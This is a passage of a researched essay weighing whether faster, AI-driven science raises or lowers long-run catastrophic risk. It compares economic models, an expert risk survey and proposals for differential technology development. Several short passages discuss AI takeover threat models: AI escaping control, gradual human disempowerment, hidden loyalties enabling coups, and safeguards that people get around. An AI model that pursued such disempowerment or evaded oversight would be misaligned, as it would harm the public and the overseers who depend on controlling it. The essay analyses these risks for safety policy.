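Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all these scenarios assume too little friction. They compare AI to electricity, a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects took a long time to arrive. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the stages in their account: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt them, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects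 transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks both arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, since a better design does not remove obstacles outside the system. Prospect magazine describes their work on hospital systems that are meant to predict conditions such as sepsis but often fail in real wards, and their point that self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

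On this view, the speed of science hardly affects the outcome, because invention is not the slow stage. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the discoveries from a sudden surge would wait to be put to use. Their account would hold even if AI never sped up science, and they separately suspect that AI may slow it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the inference that AI will be like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario shows why this inference is doubtful, since every change in it is gradual and comes through ordinary adoption, yet the outcome has no precedent. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can control AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals, and that this control does not look especially hard. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls that claim deeply wrong. Narayanan and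 Kapoor's forecast about jobs could be right even if their claim about control is not.

Deliberate misuse is an even harder case for the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they note that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The risk depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

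Their evidence comes from computer security. For years, fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until it breaks, have found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so software became safer. The authors admit that the early internet was less secure, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. In biology, they point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

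But software companies can send out a patch overnight, while a vaccine takes months or years, so the lesson may not apply to pathogens. Faster science could change the balance between attack and defence there long before hospitals adopted anything. So the claim that adoption governs outcomes fits jobs and growth much better than it fits weapons.

### What surveyed experts fear most

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible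 to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world where companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
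| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The top five scores lie within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means very little. The effect of precautions is more informative. Precautions cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) by more than half. They had less effect on the estimate for power centralisation, and the estimate for inequality and unemployment stayed at 11%. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included power centralisation.

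None of the 24 categories covers only AI that speeds up science. "Dangerous capabilities" includes AI that can develop weapons or more AI, but also deception and political strategy, so both sides of this debate can cite its high score. The result still shows that many experts rank the concentration of power alongside the dangers of new technology.

The survey is much less informative about existential risk. Its definition of a catastrophe includes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Lasting authoritarian rule falls in the same top level, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it may be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The survey also covers only five years, which gives less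 weight to slow processes like gradual disempowerment that might do most of their damage later.

The panel may be more worried than the field as a whole. Some members nominated themselves, and each member rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with strong records do. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work, so a risk with a high score is not necessarily the best one to spend money on.

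### Where safety effort would go

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the most useful early warnings will come from ordinary office work. They would track how well AI browses the web and operates commercial software rather than how well it does research tasks. They also expect waves of job losses to change public opinion well before AI transforms medicine or technology. If so, safety policymakers can expect voters to be much more hostile to AI by the time they face the hardest decisions.

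Kulveit and colleagues think making each AI system follow its designer's intentions will not be enough, because obedient systems could still produce an economy that does not serve people's interests. They would measure human influence directly, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, or how hard new laws are for people to understand. They would also restrict AI ownership of assets and require human oversight of critical decisions. They regard such limits as stopgaps, since countries that accept them may fall behind those that do not. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing such an economy.

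Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies guard against coups by auditing their systems for secret loyalties, enforcing rules against misuse by their own leaders, and sharing their most capable systems with several outside parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single hidden loyalty controls all of them. Most of this work concerns who commands an AI, and much of it would be necessary even if the AI did no science.

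Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. That includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their software. They doubt that restricting access to models can gain more than a few months, because openly available models follow the most advanced ones so closely. Narayanan would also promote the spread of AI through the economy, which could hasten the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The two programmes may or may not conflict, depending on whether AI helps people do their jobs or takes over their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish these as an open research question.

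## Whether faster science overall lowers long-run risk

People who want all science to go faster usually argue that progress has made lives longer, freer and more prosperous for several centuries, so getting more of it sooner should leave everyone better off. The philosopher Toby Ord, who describes himself as an advocate for progress, points out in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that this argument leaves out how humanity's future ends.

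Ord imagines a burst of faster progress that puts everything, including technology, population and moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. Suppose quality of life is 1 today and will be 10 when humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, for example because the Sun burns out, people skip a year at 1 and get an extra year at 10, a gain of 9. But progress might cause the end, perhaps through a weapon so destructive and easy to make that civilisation cannot survive its invention. In that case the end also comes a year sooner, so people skip a year at 1 without getting an extra year at 10, a loss of 1.

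Ord takes no view on which kind of ending is more likely. With these numbers, a year's advance is beneficial on average unless the chance of a self-inflicted end exceeds 90%, a result more favorable to speeding up science than his warning suggests. But the possible gain and loss are both tiny compared with the value of the whole future. As in the earlier example of cures brought forward by ten years, even a small effect on the chance of survival would outweigh them.

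Faster progress could bring earlier defences against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The benefit would be small because the natural risk of human extinction is low, which Ord and two colleagues estimated in 2019 to be below one in 870,000 a year. Nearly all the risk that speed could change comes from human activity.

### Risks that build up and risks met once

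Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since each year with them brings another chance of war. A transition risk arises once, when people move from one condition to another, as they might when they first build an AI that could escape their control. Waiting adds to state risk but not to transition risk, which it may reduce if people use the time to prepare.

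Suppose a civilisation waits 100 years, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and then goes through a transition with a 10% risk. It has a 90.5% chance of surviving the wait and an 81.4% chance of surviving both, so the total risk is 18.6%. Halving the wait raises the total to 19.1% if haste increases the transition risk to 15%, but lowers it to 16.3% if haste increases the transition risk only to 12%. The break-even point is a transition risk of about 14.4%.

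Haste could therefore raise the transition risk quite a lot and still lower total risk, but only because the yearly risk is fairly high. At 0.01% a year, halving the wait would lower total risk only if the transition risk stayed below about 10.5%. So someone who favours speed has to believe that the present is dangerous or that haste would hardly raise the transition risk.

### When wealth buys safety

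*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers the most fully worked-out argument that speed lowers risk. It begins with state risk alone, where the hazard rate (the yearly probability of catastrophe) depends only on the level of technology. The area under a plot of the hazard rate over time is the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). For example, an X of 0.43 gives a 65% chance.

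Faster progress takes civilisation through the same levels of technology in less time, which lowers the cumulative risk. A civilisation that goes through a dangerous stretch twice as fast bears half the risk of that stretch. Speed improves long-run survival only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, even with a temporary burst of speed. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice, because any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help either, since people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

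So far nothing explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. Their answer is that richer societies buy more safety. In the second part of the model, a planner decides each year what share x of potential output people consume. The rest goes on safety, either directly, through measures such as pandemic detection, or indirectly, when governments ban profitable but risky methods of production. The hazard rate is

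hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is again the level of technology. A higher α means that technology brings more danger, and a higher β means that giving up consumption removes more of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. A society could then hold its consumption steady, put all further growth into safety, and watch the risk fall. They also assume diminishing returns to safety spending.

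The planner's choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with another exponent, γ (gamma). To someone who is twice as rich, an extra pound is worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot and people have less to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner starts to spend on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have claimed to find one in pollution.

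Long-run survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1. Above 1, the value of the future levels off while the benefit of further consumption keeps shrinking, so the planner tolerates less and less risk. If γ is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly or not at all, so a catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

Their illustration starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard rate, now about 0.1% a year, starts to fall around 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is then about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

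The gain is small enough that a one-off risk of 1.1% from the leap itself would cancel it. By the same calculation, a ten-year halt at today's level of technology would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile if it removed slightly more than 1% of transition risk. Both figures would be roughly ten times larger if today's hazard rate were 1% a year. The model provides a strong argument against stopping permanently but, at its assumed risk level, little argument against a pause of a few years.

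*Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, draws a much stronger lesson from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. It concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun", and applies this to companies that delay product launches.

### Where the argument breaks down

The result assumes that everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where this fails because safety improves over time at a fixed pace, regardless of how fast technology advances. In the example, the hazard rate is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows a little more slowly than in proportion to time, total risk is finite and survival is possible. If it grows a little faster, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

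AI-driven science could easily resemble this example if institutions fail to keep up with it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. The model would be reassuring if AI also sped up treaties and the habits of caution that people usually learn from accidents. Otherwise, the order in which dangers and safeguards arrive matters, and a theorem about uniform speed can't establish whether faster science lowers long-run risk.

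Transition risk further complicates the question. If each invention carries the same danger however many others are under way, faster science doesn't change the total risk; people just draw the same balls from Bostrom's urn sooner. Speed raises the total risk if inventing many things at once makes each one more dangerous, and lowers it if doing so makes each one safer.

Good policy can shift this balance in favour of speed, because one safety measure may cover many experiments. A city that tests its wastewater for new pathogens guards against releases from every laboratory, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. But in the model this advantage begins only when society starts giving up consumption for safety, around 2049 in the simulation. Before then, speed raises transition risk whenever haste makes each invention more dangerous. Real governments already spend something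 on safety, so the date is not a literal prediction. Still, the model is least favourable to speed in the years that matter most for AI.

In the abstract of a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Growth could also be too fast, and a century of progress in a decade could be above or below the risk-minimising rate.

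Many readers will find the assumption of a planner the hardest to accept. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that spending on existential risk is far from optimal even for a society that cares little about the distant future.

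Some evidence suggests that countries spend more on safety as they grow richer. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that health has taken a growing share of research spending in rich countries, and that the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of that spending protects the people or countries that pay for it, whereas preventing extinction protects everyone, so each country can hope that another will pay for it.

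Rivalry between countries may keep risk from falling as they grow richer. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft of the model, objected that countries buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and would keep doing so however rich they became. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise makes the fall in risk conditional on coordination. It adds that if people fix an AI's values before they understand the danger, the AI might permanently underestimate it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) identifies a trap that could catch even a single country. A high risk of extinction gives people less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. Growing wealth has the opposite effect, but that effect won't necessarily be larger.

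### How much risk growth is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how growth affects risk, while Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

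The answer depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly with wealth that society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and the chance of extinction would have reached one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI carries a yearly risk of 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the decision is.

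His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for various rewards.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
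| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because consumption can do a person only so much good. Longer life justifies a much larger gamble. An individual dies whether the cause is cancer or a catastrophe, so a lower chance of one can make up for a higher chance of the other.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity survives in the long run only if γ is above 1. But at the values of 2 and 3 in the table, Jones finds that growth alone justifies very little risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly acknowledge that when γ is above 1, the extra consumption from faster growth benefits people mainly in the short run, while the loss from extinction is permanent. Anyone who accepts their model therefore has to defend speed on the grounds that it saves lives or lowers risk,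 because greater prosperity isn't enough to justify it.

Jones assumes that a world without AI has no extinction risk, so AI can only add to it. This may make AI look worse than it is, because people could reasonably accept a larger gamble if AI helped to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. On the other hand, he lets society choose only between taking the risk now and never taking it. He notes that it might be better to wait until safety research has reduced the risk.

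Jones later estimated how much that research is worth. The value that people in the United States place on their own lives implies that each would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on the problem is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if future generations are given no weight. This finding is compatible with wanting faster science in general.

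### One more year of science

Clancy studies a more specific danger, that science will soon let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He calls the years after this becomes possible the "time of perils". To find out whether science is still worth speeding up, he compares the normal course of events with a scenario in which all science stops for a year. The pause delays both the benefits of science and the start of the time of perils.

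He estimates that a year of science raises everyone's income by 0.25% in all later years. World life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years annually, and he credits science with 56% of that, or about ten weeks of extra life for each year of research. In his measure of welfare, the extra income improves a person's life by about 0.125% and the extra health by 0.261%, so health accounts for two-thirds of the benefit.

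Clancy explains the break-even point with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. One more year of science exposes the child to one more year of peril, which adds a chance d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lives. The benefits take decades to arrive, so only the grandchild enjoys them, and they come to 0.386% of one life. The expected loss equals the benefit when d is about 0.2% a year. In his preferred model, which treats health and population more realistically, the break-even point is 0.12%.

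The value of d comes from a forecasting tournament in which about 170 people debated existential risks. Half were superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term questions, and half were specialists. Clancy concludes that a d between 0.002% and 0.04% a year best matches their forecasts. These figures are a sixtieth and a third of the break-even level, so the benefits of science outweigh its harms on either estimate. He calculates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

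This result leaves out extinction. The specialists' forecasts of deaths from engineered pandemics are about 20 times higher than the superforecasters', but their forecasts of extinction are 140 times higher. In one version of the model, anyone who believes the specialists and thinks the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up. Anyone who believes the superforecasters would need to value the future extraordinarily highly to reach the same conclusion. People who care about the long run value the future at far more than 100 years of present welfare, so for them the answer depends mostly on which forecasters they trust.

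Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Only 14 of the specialists were in biosecurity, a small group on which to base a policy for all of science. But some of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he wrote the report, disagree. According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, the organisation's biosecurity team thinks the tournament forecasts badly underestimate biological risk in the coming decades. If the specialists' forecasts were too low by a factor of more than three, science would fail Clancy's test even without any risk of extinction.

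The same forecasts give some support to the idea that danger will rise and then fall. The specialists' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of people will rise from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, and later fall to 0.05%. If they are right, faster science could get people through the worst period sooner. Clancy warns that most of these changes are much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters, so they are weak evidence.

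His time of perils also covers only biology. He leaves out the danger from AI itself, partly because companies drive progress in AI and his policies would affect universities. AI still matters to his argument, because if it eventually produced strong defences against engineered viruses, faster biology in the meantime would give attackers their tools before those defences existed.

### The cost of waiting

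Delaying science also leads to deaths. Some people will die of diseases that research could cure a decade from now, and each year by which those cures come sooner would save some of them. Berger and Oehlsen point out that vaccines and antibiotics have saved hundreds of millions of lives. Each year of delay in developing them would have meant many more deaths.

Ord replies that this argument may depend on discounting the future. Economists often give a benefit less weight the later it comes, and with a high enough discount rate, early cures can outweigh an earlier extinction. If faster progress turned out to be bad for humanity over its whole lifespan, the remaining case for it would amount to what Ord calls "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

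That is fair to someone who is simply impatient, but people can favour the present for other reasons. Some think we owe more to people who already exist than to people who may never be born. Clancy gives future people equal weight but discounts because he doubts that anyone can predict how a policy will affect them. That is a good reason to discount small gains in income two centuries from now, but not extinction, whose effect on later centuries is easy to predict. He models extinction risk separately.

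Giving priority to people alive today doesn't necessarily favour haste either. In Jones's figures, successful AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. A five-year delay that did nothing for safety would therefore lead to extra deaths equal to about 2.5% of the population. If a delay of that length cut the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points, it would on average prevent more deaths among people alive today than it caused.

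Caring more about the distant future can also raise the risk of extinction that is worth accepting. Jones finds that as the discount rate falls towards zero, the acceptable risk falls to zero if AI only makes people richer, but can rise above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. Longer lives would benefit every later generation and mean that more people are alive at any time. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and Jones shows that a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this.

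These huge numbers depend on the assumption that the gamble must be taken now or never. If people could get the same long lives by waiting 50 years for safer AI, a planner who didn't discount the future would wait, because the delay would lose far less than a catastrophe would. The harm that delay does to people who are ill today is a serious moral consideration. But for someone who weighs all generations equally, it is a strong argument against waiting only if waiting is dangerous or might become permanent.

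### Paying for progress and safety at once

Coefficient Giving funds both faster science and protection against catastrophe, and it has supported much of the research on how they conflict, including Clancy's report and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen defend funding both by arguing that safety is a form of progress and that progress depends on it. They write that a public backlash after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 kept new nuclear plants from coming online in the United States for 30 years. Better safety at one plant might have done more for nuclear power than faster construction. Scientific progress can also improve safety. Laboratories can search wastewater for unknown pathogens only because earlier research made it cheap to read billions of genetic fragments.

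They accept that speed and safety sometimes conflict. They think the US government was plausibly too lax in 2017 when it lifted a ban on funding experiments that could create pandemic pathogens. Ethics boards, on the other hand, were set up after serious abuses but now delay low-risk studies by months.

The conflict is greatest in Coefficient Giving's grants for metascience, the study of how to fund and conduct research better. Improving science in general also improves biology, including the ability to make new pathogens. Coefficient Giving therefore devotes about 20% of its metascience portfolio to work that should also help biosecurity. Berger and Oehlsen believe this is enough to make the portfolio as a whole reduce biological risk, but they give no calculation. With a 20/80 split, it would be enough only if each dollar spent on the protective work removed more than four times as much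 risk as each dollar spent on the other work added. That it does so is a guess, though a plausible one if few others fund the protective work.

Coefficient Giving handles AI differently. It spends most of its AI budget on preventing the worst outcomes, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and much weaker reasons to pay for safety that benefits everyone. It can do this without deciding whether faster science is good overall. Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about speed, a philanthropist's money would barely change the pace of AI but could pay for a substantial share of the safety research.

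## The case for speeding up protective science first

Funding too small to change the pace of AI much might still affect what people use AI for first. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt based their March 2025 proposal for Forethought on that possibility. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest source of existential risk today, but they think some applications of AI would help people get through it, and that a determined group could get those applications working sooner than the market would.

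Some of the applications would help people understand what is coming. A forecasting system with a strong record could warn governments about a new technology before it arrives, and rivals who trusted the same system might at least agree about the facts. Other tools would check claims or rate how truthful other AI systems are. The list also includes AI for philosophy, because humanity could make a catastrophic moral mistake without noticing.

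Other applications would help people cooperate. Negotiations often fail because time is short, there are too many parties, or each side is hiding something. AI negotiators could explore a huge range of possible agreements without revealing any party's secrets. Treaties also fail for lack of trust, and an AI inspector could in principle examine a laboratory and report only whether it was building a weapon.

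Forethought acknowledges that these coordination tools could also do harm. A small clique could use them to take and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could encourage extortion, since a threat works better when the person making it cannot back down. Humanity might also bind itself to a choice before it was wise enough to choose well. Nielsen's doubt about whether anyone can tell which technologies are protective applies strongly to these tools. It applies much less to the remaining group, which deals with specific dangers. That group includes automated research on AI safety, better security against the theft of powerful models, and systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA or detect an outbreak early.

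### How to get a tool sooner

Forethought sees an opportunity in each of the inputs an AI application depends on, including data. A system that helps leaders avoid serious mistakes would need a collection of past mistakes to learn from. Researchers could save the working notes and conversations that published papers leave out, so that later models could learn how people do research. Tests that a computer can score serve a similar purpose, because developers can train a model directly against them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, could improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go settle who has won. Someone who wanted better negotiation tools might start by writing a good test of negotiation.

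Developers can also build scaffolding, which is software built around an existing model to help it with a particular task. Good scaffolding can make a task possible before the next model arrives. Another approach is to direct computing power to protective work. This will matter more as AI takes over research, because whoever allocates the computers will increasingly decide which fields advance. Forethought wants supporters of protective work to win over company leaders and governments before that happens. The last approach, which has little to do with AI, is to fix in advance the problems that keep people from using a useful tool. They may ignore it because it is awkward to use, because they don't trust its maker, or because it would expose private information.

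Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept much of the objection that companies will build anything valuable without help. They find it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades, and they expect a gain of only weeks or a few months for the most profitable ones. Outside funding may even displace a company that was about to do the same work. But they argue that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that funders might bring applications with weak commercial incentives forward by many months or even years.

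The reply is convincing for goods that mainly benefit people who do not pay for them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites AI that checks published studies by repeating them and research into treatments that nobody can patent. Pathogen surveillance and treaty verification have the same problem. Forecasting and negotiation tools are less clear cases, because banks and law firms would pay for them. If companies won't fund a tool's development, it may also have no buyers once it exists, so a funder who pays to develop it may have to pay for its adoption too.

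New models could also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to an earlier generation of translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that a brief advantage is enough if it comes at a crucial time, and they recommend aiming for near-term gains because the technology is easier to predict. They also prefer good datasets to scaffolding designed for one model. That is sensible, but it means that their four levers are not equally good. Scaffolding helps only if its builders correctly guess when the crucial months will come, which matters less for a dataset because it stays useful for longer.

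Sometimes it is better to wait before building a tool. IFP's example is formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software does what it should. Verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive today, but a few more improvements in AI coding could suddenly make it affordable. Slow purchasing rules would then delay governments, but they could reform those rules now.

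Forethought suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should make these applications a focus today, and that the share could reasonably exceed half once the applications matter more. It argues that the area is neglected and that many people can work on separate tools in parallel, whereas political work has only a few important levers and people get in each other's way. The 30% figure is a judgement with no calculation behind it. The proposal would also require less change than the figure suggests, because the advice includes staying in one's current field and preparing its work for automation, for instance by documenting good examples that an AI could learn from.

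### The exposure window

Forethought's case depends on small differences in timing. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 24, researchers discover the countermeasure in month 27, and deploying it takes six more months. The exposure window is then nine months, from month 24 to month 33. The table shows how various changes would affect the window.

| Change | Danger arrives | Countermeasure discovered | Countermeasure working | Exposure window |
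|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 27 | Month 33 | 9 months |
| Both discoveries happen twice as fast | Month 12 | Month 13.5 | Month 19.5 | 7.5 months |
| Countermeasure discovered 4 months sooner | Month 24 | Month 23 | Month 29 | 5 months |
| Deployment takes 1 month | Month 24 | Month 27 | Month 28 | 4 months |
| Countermeasure 4 months sooner and deployment in 1 month | Month 24 | Month 23 | Month 24 | None |

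Doubling the speed of research removes only a month and a half, because deployment still takes six months, and the danger arrives a year sooner. Quicker deployment alone does slightly better than a four-month head start in the laboratory. This suggests that people who want to use AI for protection should spend much of their effort on factories, purchasing rules and trials, even though research may look more exciting.

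These figures assume that protective research does nothing to hasten the danger. In practice there may be some spillover, which is the share of a speed-up in protective work that also speeds up the dangerous work. Call that share s. A four-month gain for the countermeasure then brings the danger forward by 4 × s months, so the window shrinks by only

4 × (1 − s) months

If s is one-half, the danger arrives in month 22 and the window shrinks from nine months to seven, instead of to five. If s is 1, the head start doesn't shorten the window at all, and if s is above 1, it lengthens it. Spillover also reopens the window in the table's last row, by 4 × s months. Faster deployment rarely has this drawback, because vaccinating people doesn't teach anyone to make a virus.

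Spillover is the main reason to worry that Forethought's programme would speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that many useful applications are far from core AI research. They expect a negotiation tool, for example, to have a very small net effect, because it might attract some extra investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from other AI work. They concede that automating research in one field could help automate it in others. In those cases, they would weigh the benefit of having the application early against the value of the extra time people would have had without it.

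That is the right comparison, but they do not estimate either side. The reassuring reply also covers the easier cases. Automated safety research is among the most important applications on their list, but it probably has one of the largest spillovers into AI capability, whereas a wastewater test for pathogens has almost none. An AI that can design and run safety experiments can do much the same for capability research. Someone who thinks faster AI is very dangerous could therefore support much of the programme and reject its most ambitious item.

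A delay before a dangerous capability spreads could give defenders more time. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports estimates that openly downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). If the capability in the example first appeared in a closely guarded model, open models would have it between months 27 and 36, and the countermeasure would be working in month 33. A nine-month delay would be just long enough, but a three-month delay would leave the public exposed for six months. The delay also depends on effective safeguards, and the Singapore Consensus warns that developers are distributing models with advanced biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that people can consistently get around.

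### Which technologies count as protective

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, gives a reason to focus on when technologies arrive. Bostrom once conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless science effectively stops. If that is roughly true, a dangerous technology will arrive whatever anyone does, but people may still influence what arrives before it. In the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg points out that vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

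*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, defines these terms in his chapter. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as when a power plant adds carbon capture. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the dangerous technology, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. For example, some scientists have proposed vaccines that spread on their own through wild animals. These would be cheap, but releasing a contagious virus would be dangerous, so a vaccine that does not rely on a virus would be a safer substitute.

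The differences between safety, substitute and defensive technologies matter when somebody refuses to cooperate. A safety technology works only if the people who control the dangerous technology install it and use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use, but military officers resented them, adoption lagged for years, and someone may have set the codes to all zeros. A substitute works only if it is attractive enough for people to switch from the dangerous technology. A defence such as a vaccine protects its user whatever the attacker decides, which makes it especially valuable against a cult or a hostile state.

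In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader philosophy centred on defence, which he calls "d/acc". Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that the name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He is enthusiastic about technology in general but fears that superintelligent AI could bring doom or permanently disempower people. He also fears some of the proposed remedies. Bostrom had suggested that only near-total surveillance or a single world authority might protect civilisation from cheap destructive technologies, and IFP reads Buterin's programme as an attempt to gain protection without concentrating power.

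Buterin's extra condition rules out some tools that Forethought would consider. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their work as defensive acceleration specialised to AI, with a narrower focus on existential security, but they suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems might one day enforce parts of a treaty. A vaccine or a lamp that disinfects the air fits Buterin's philosophy easily, while an AI that can compel governments fits only if many independent parties control it. Given Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's work on coups, his condition seems well worth keeping, even if it makes some tools less effective.

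Sandberg sees another advantage in acceleration, which is that a single convinced funder can start a beneficial project even if all the others mistakenly decline. Harmful actions can go ahead in the same way, when any one of many actors can take them and just one misjudges the harm. The argument therefore assumes that the project is beneficial. If a supposedly protective project has a high spillover, the funder most likely to back it is the one who has underestimated that spillover.

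### Evidence that people can steer research

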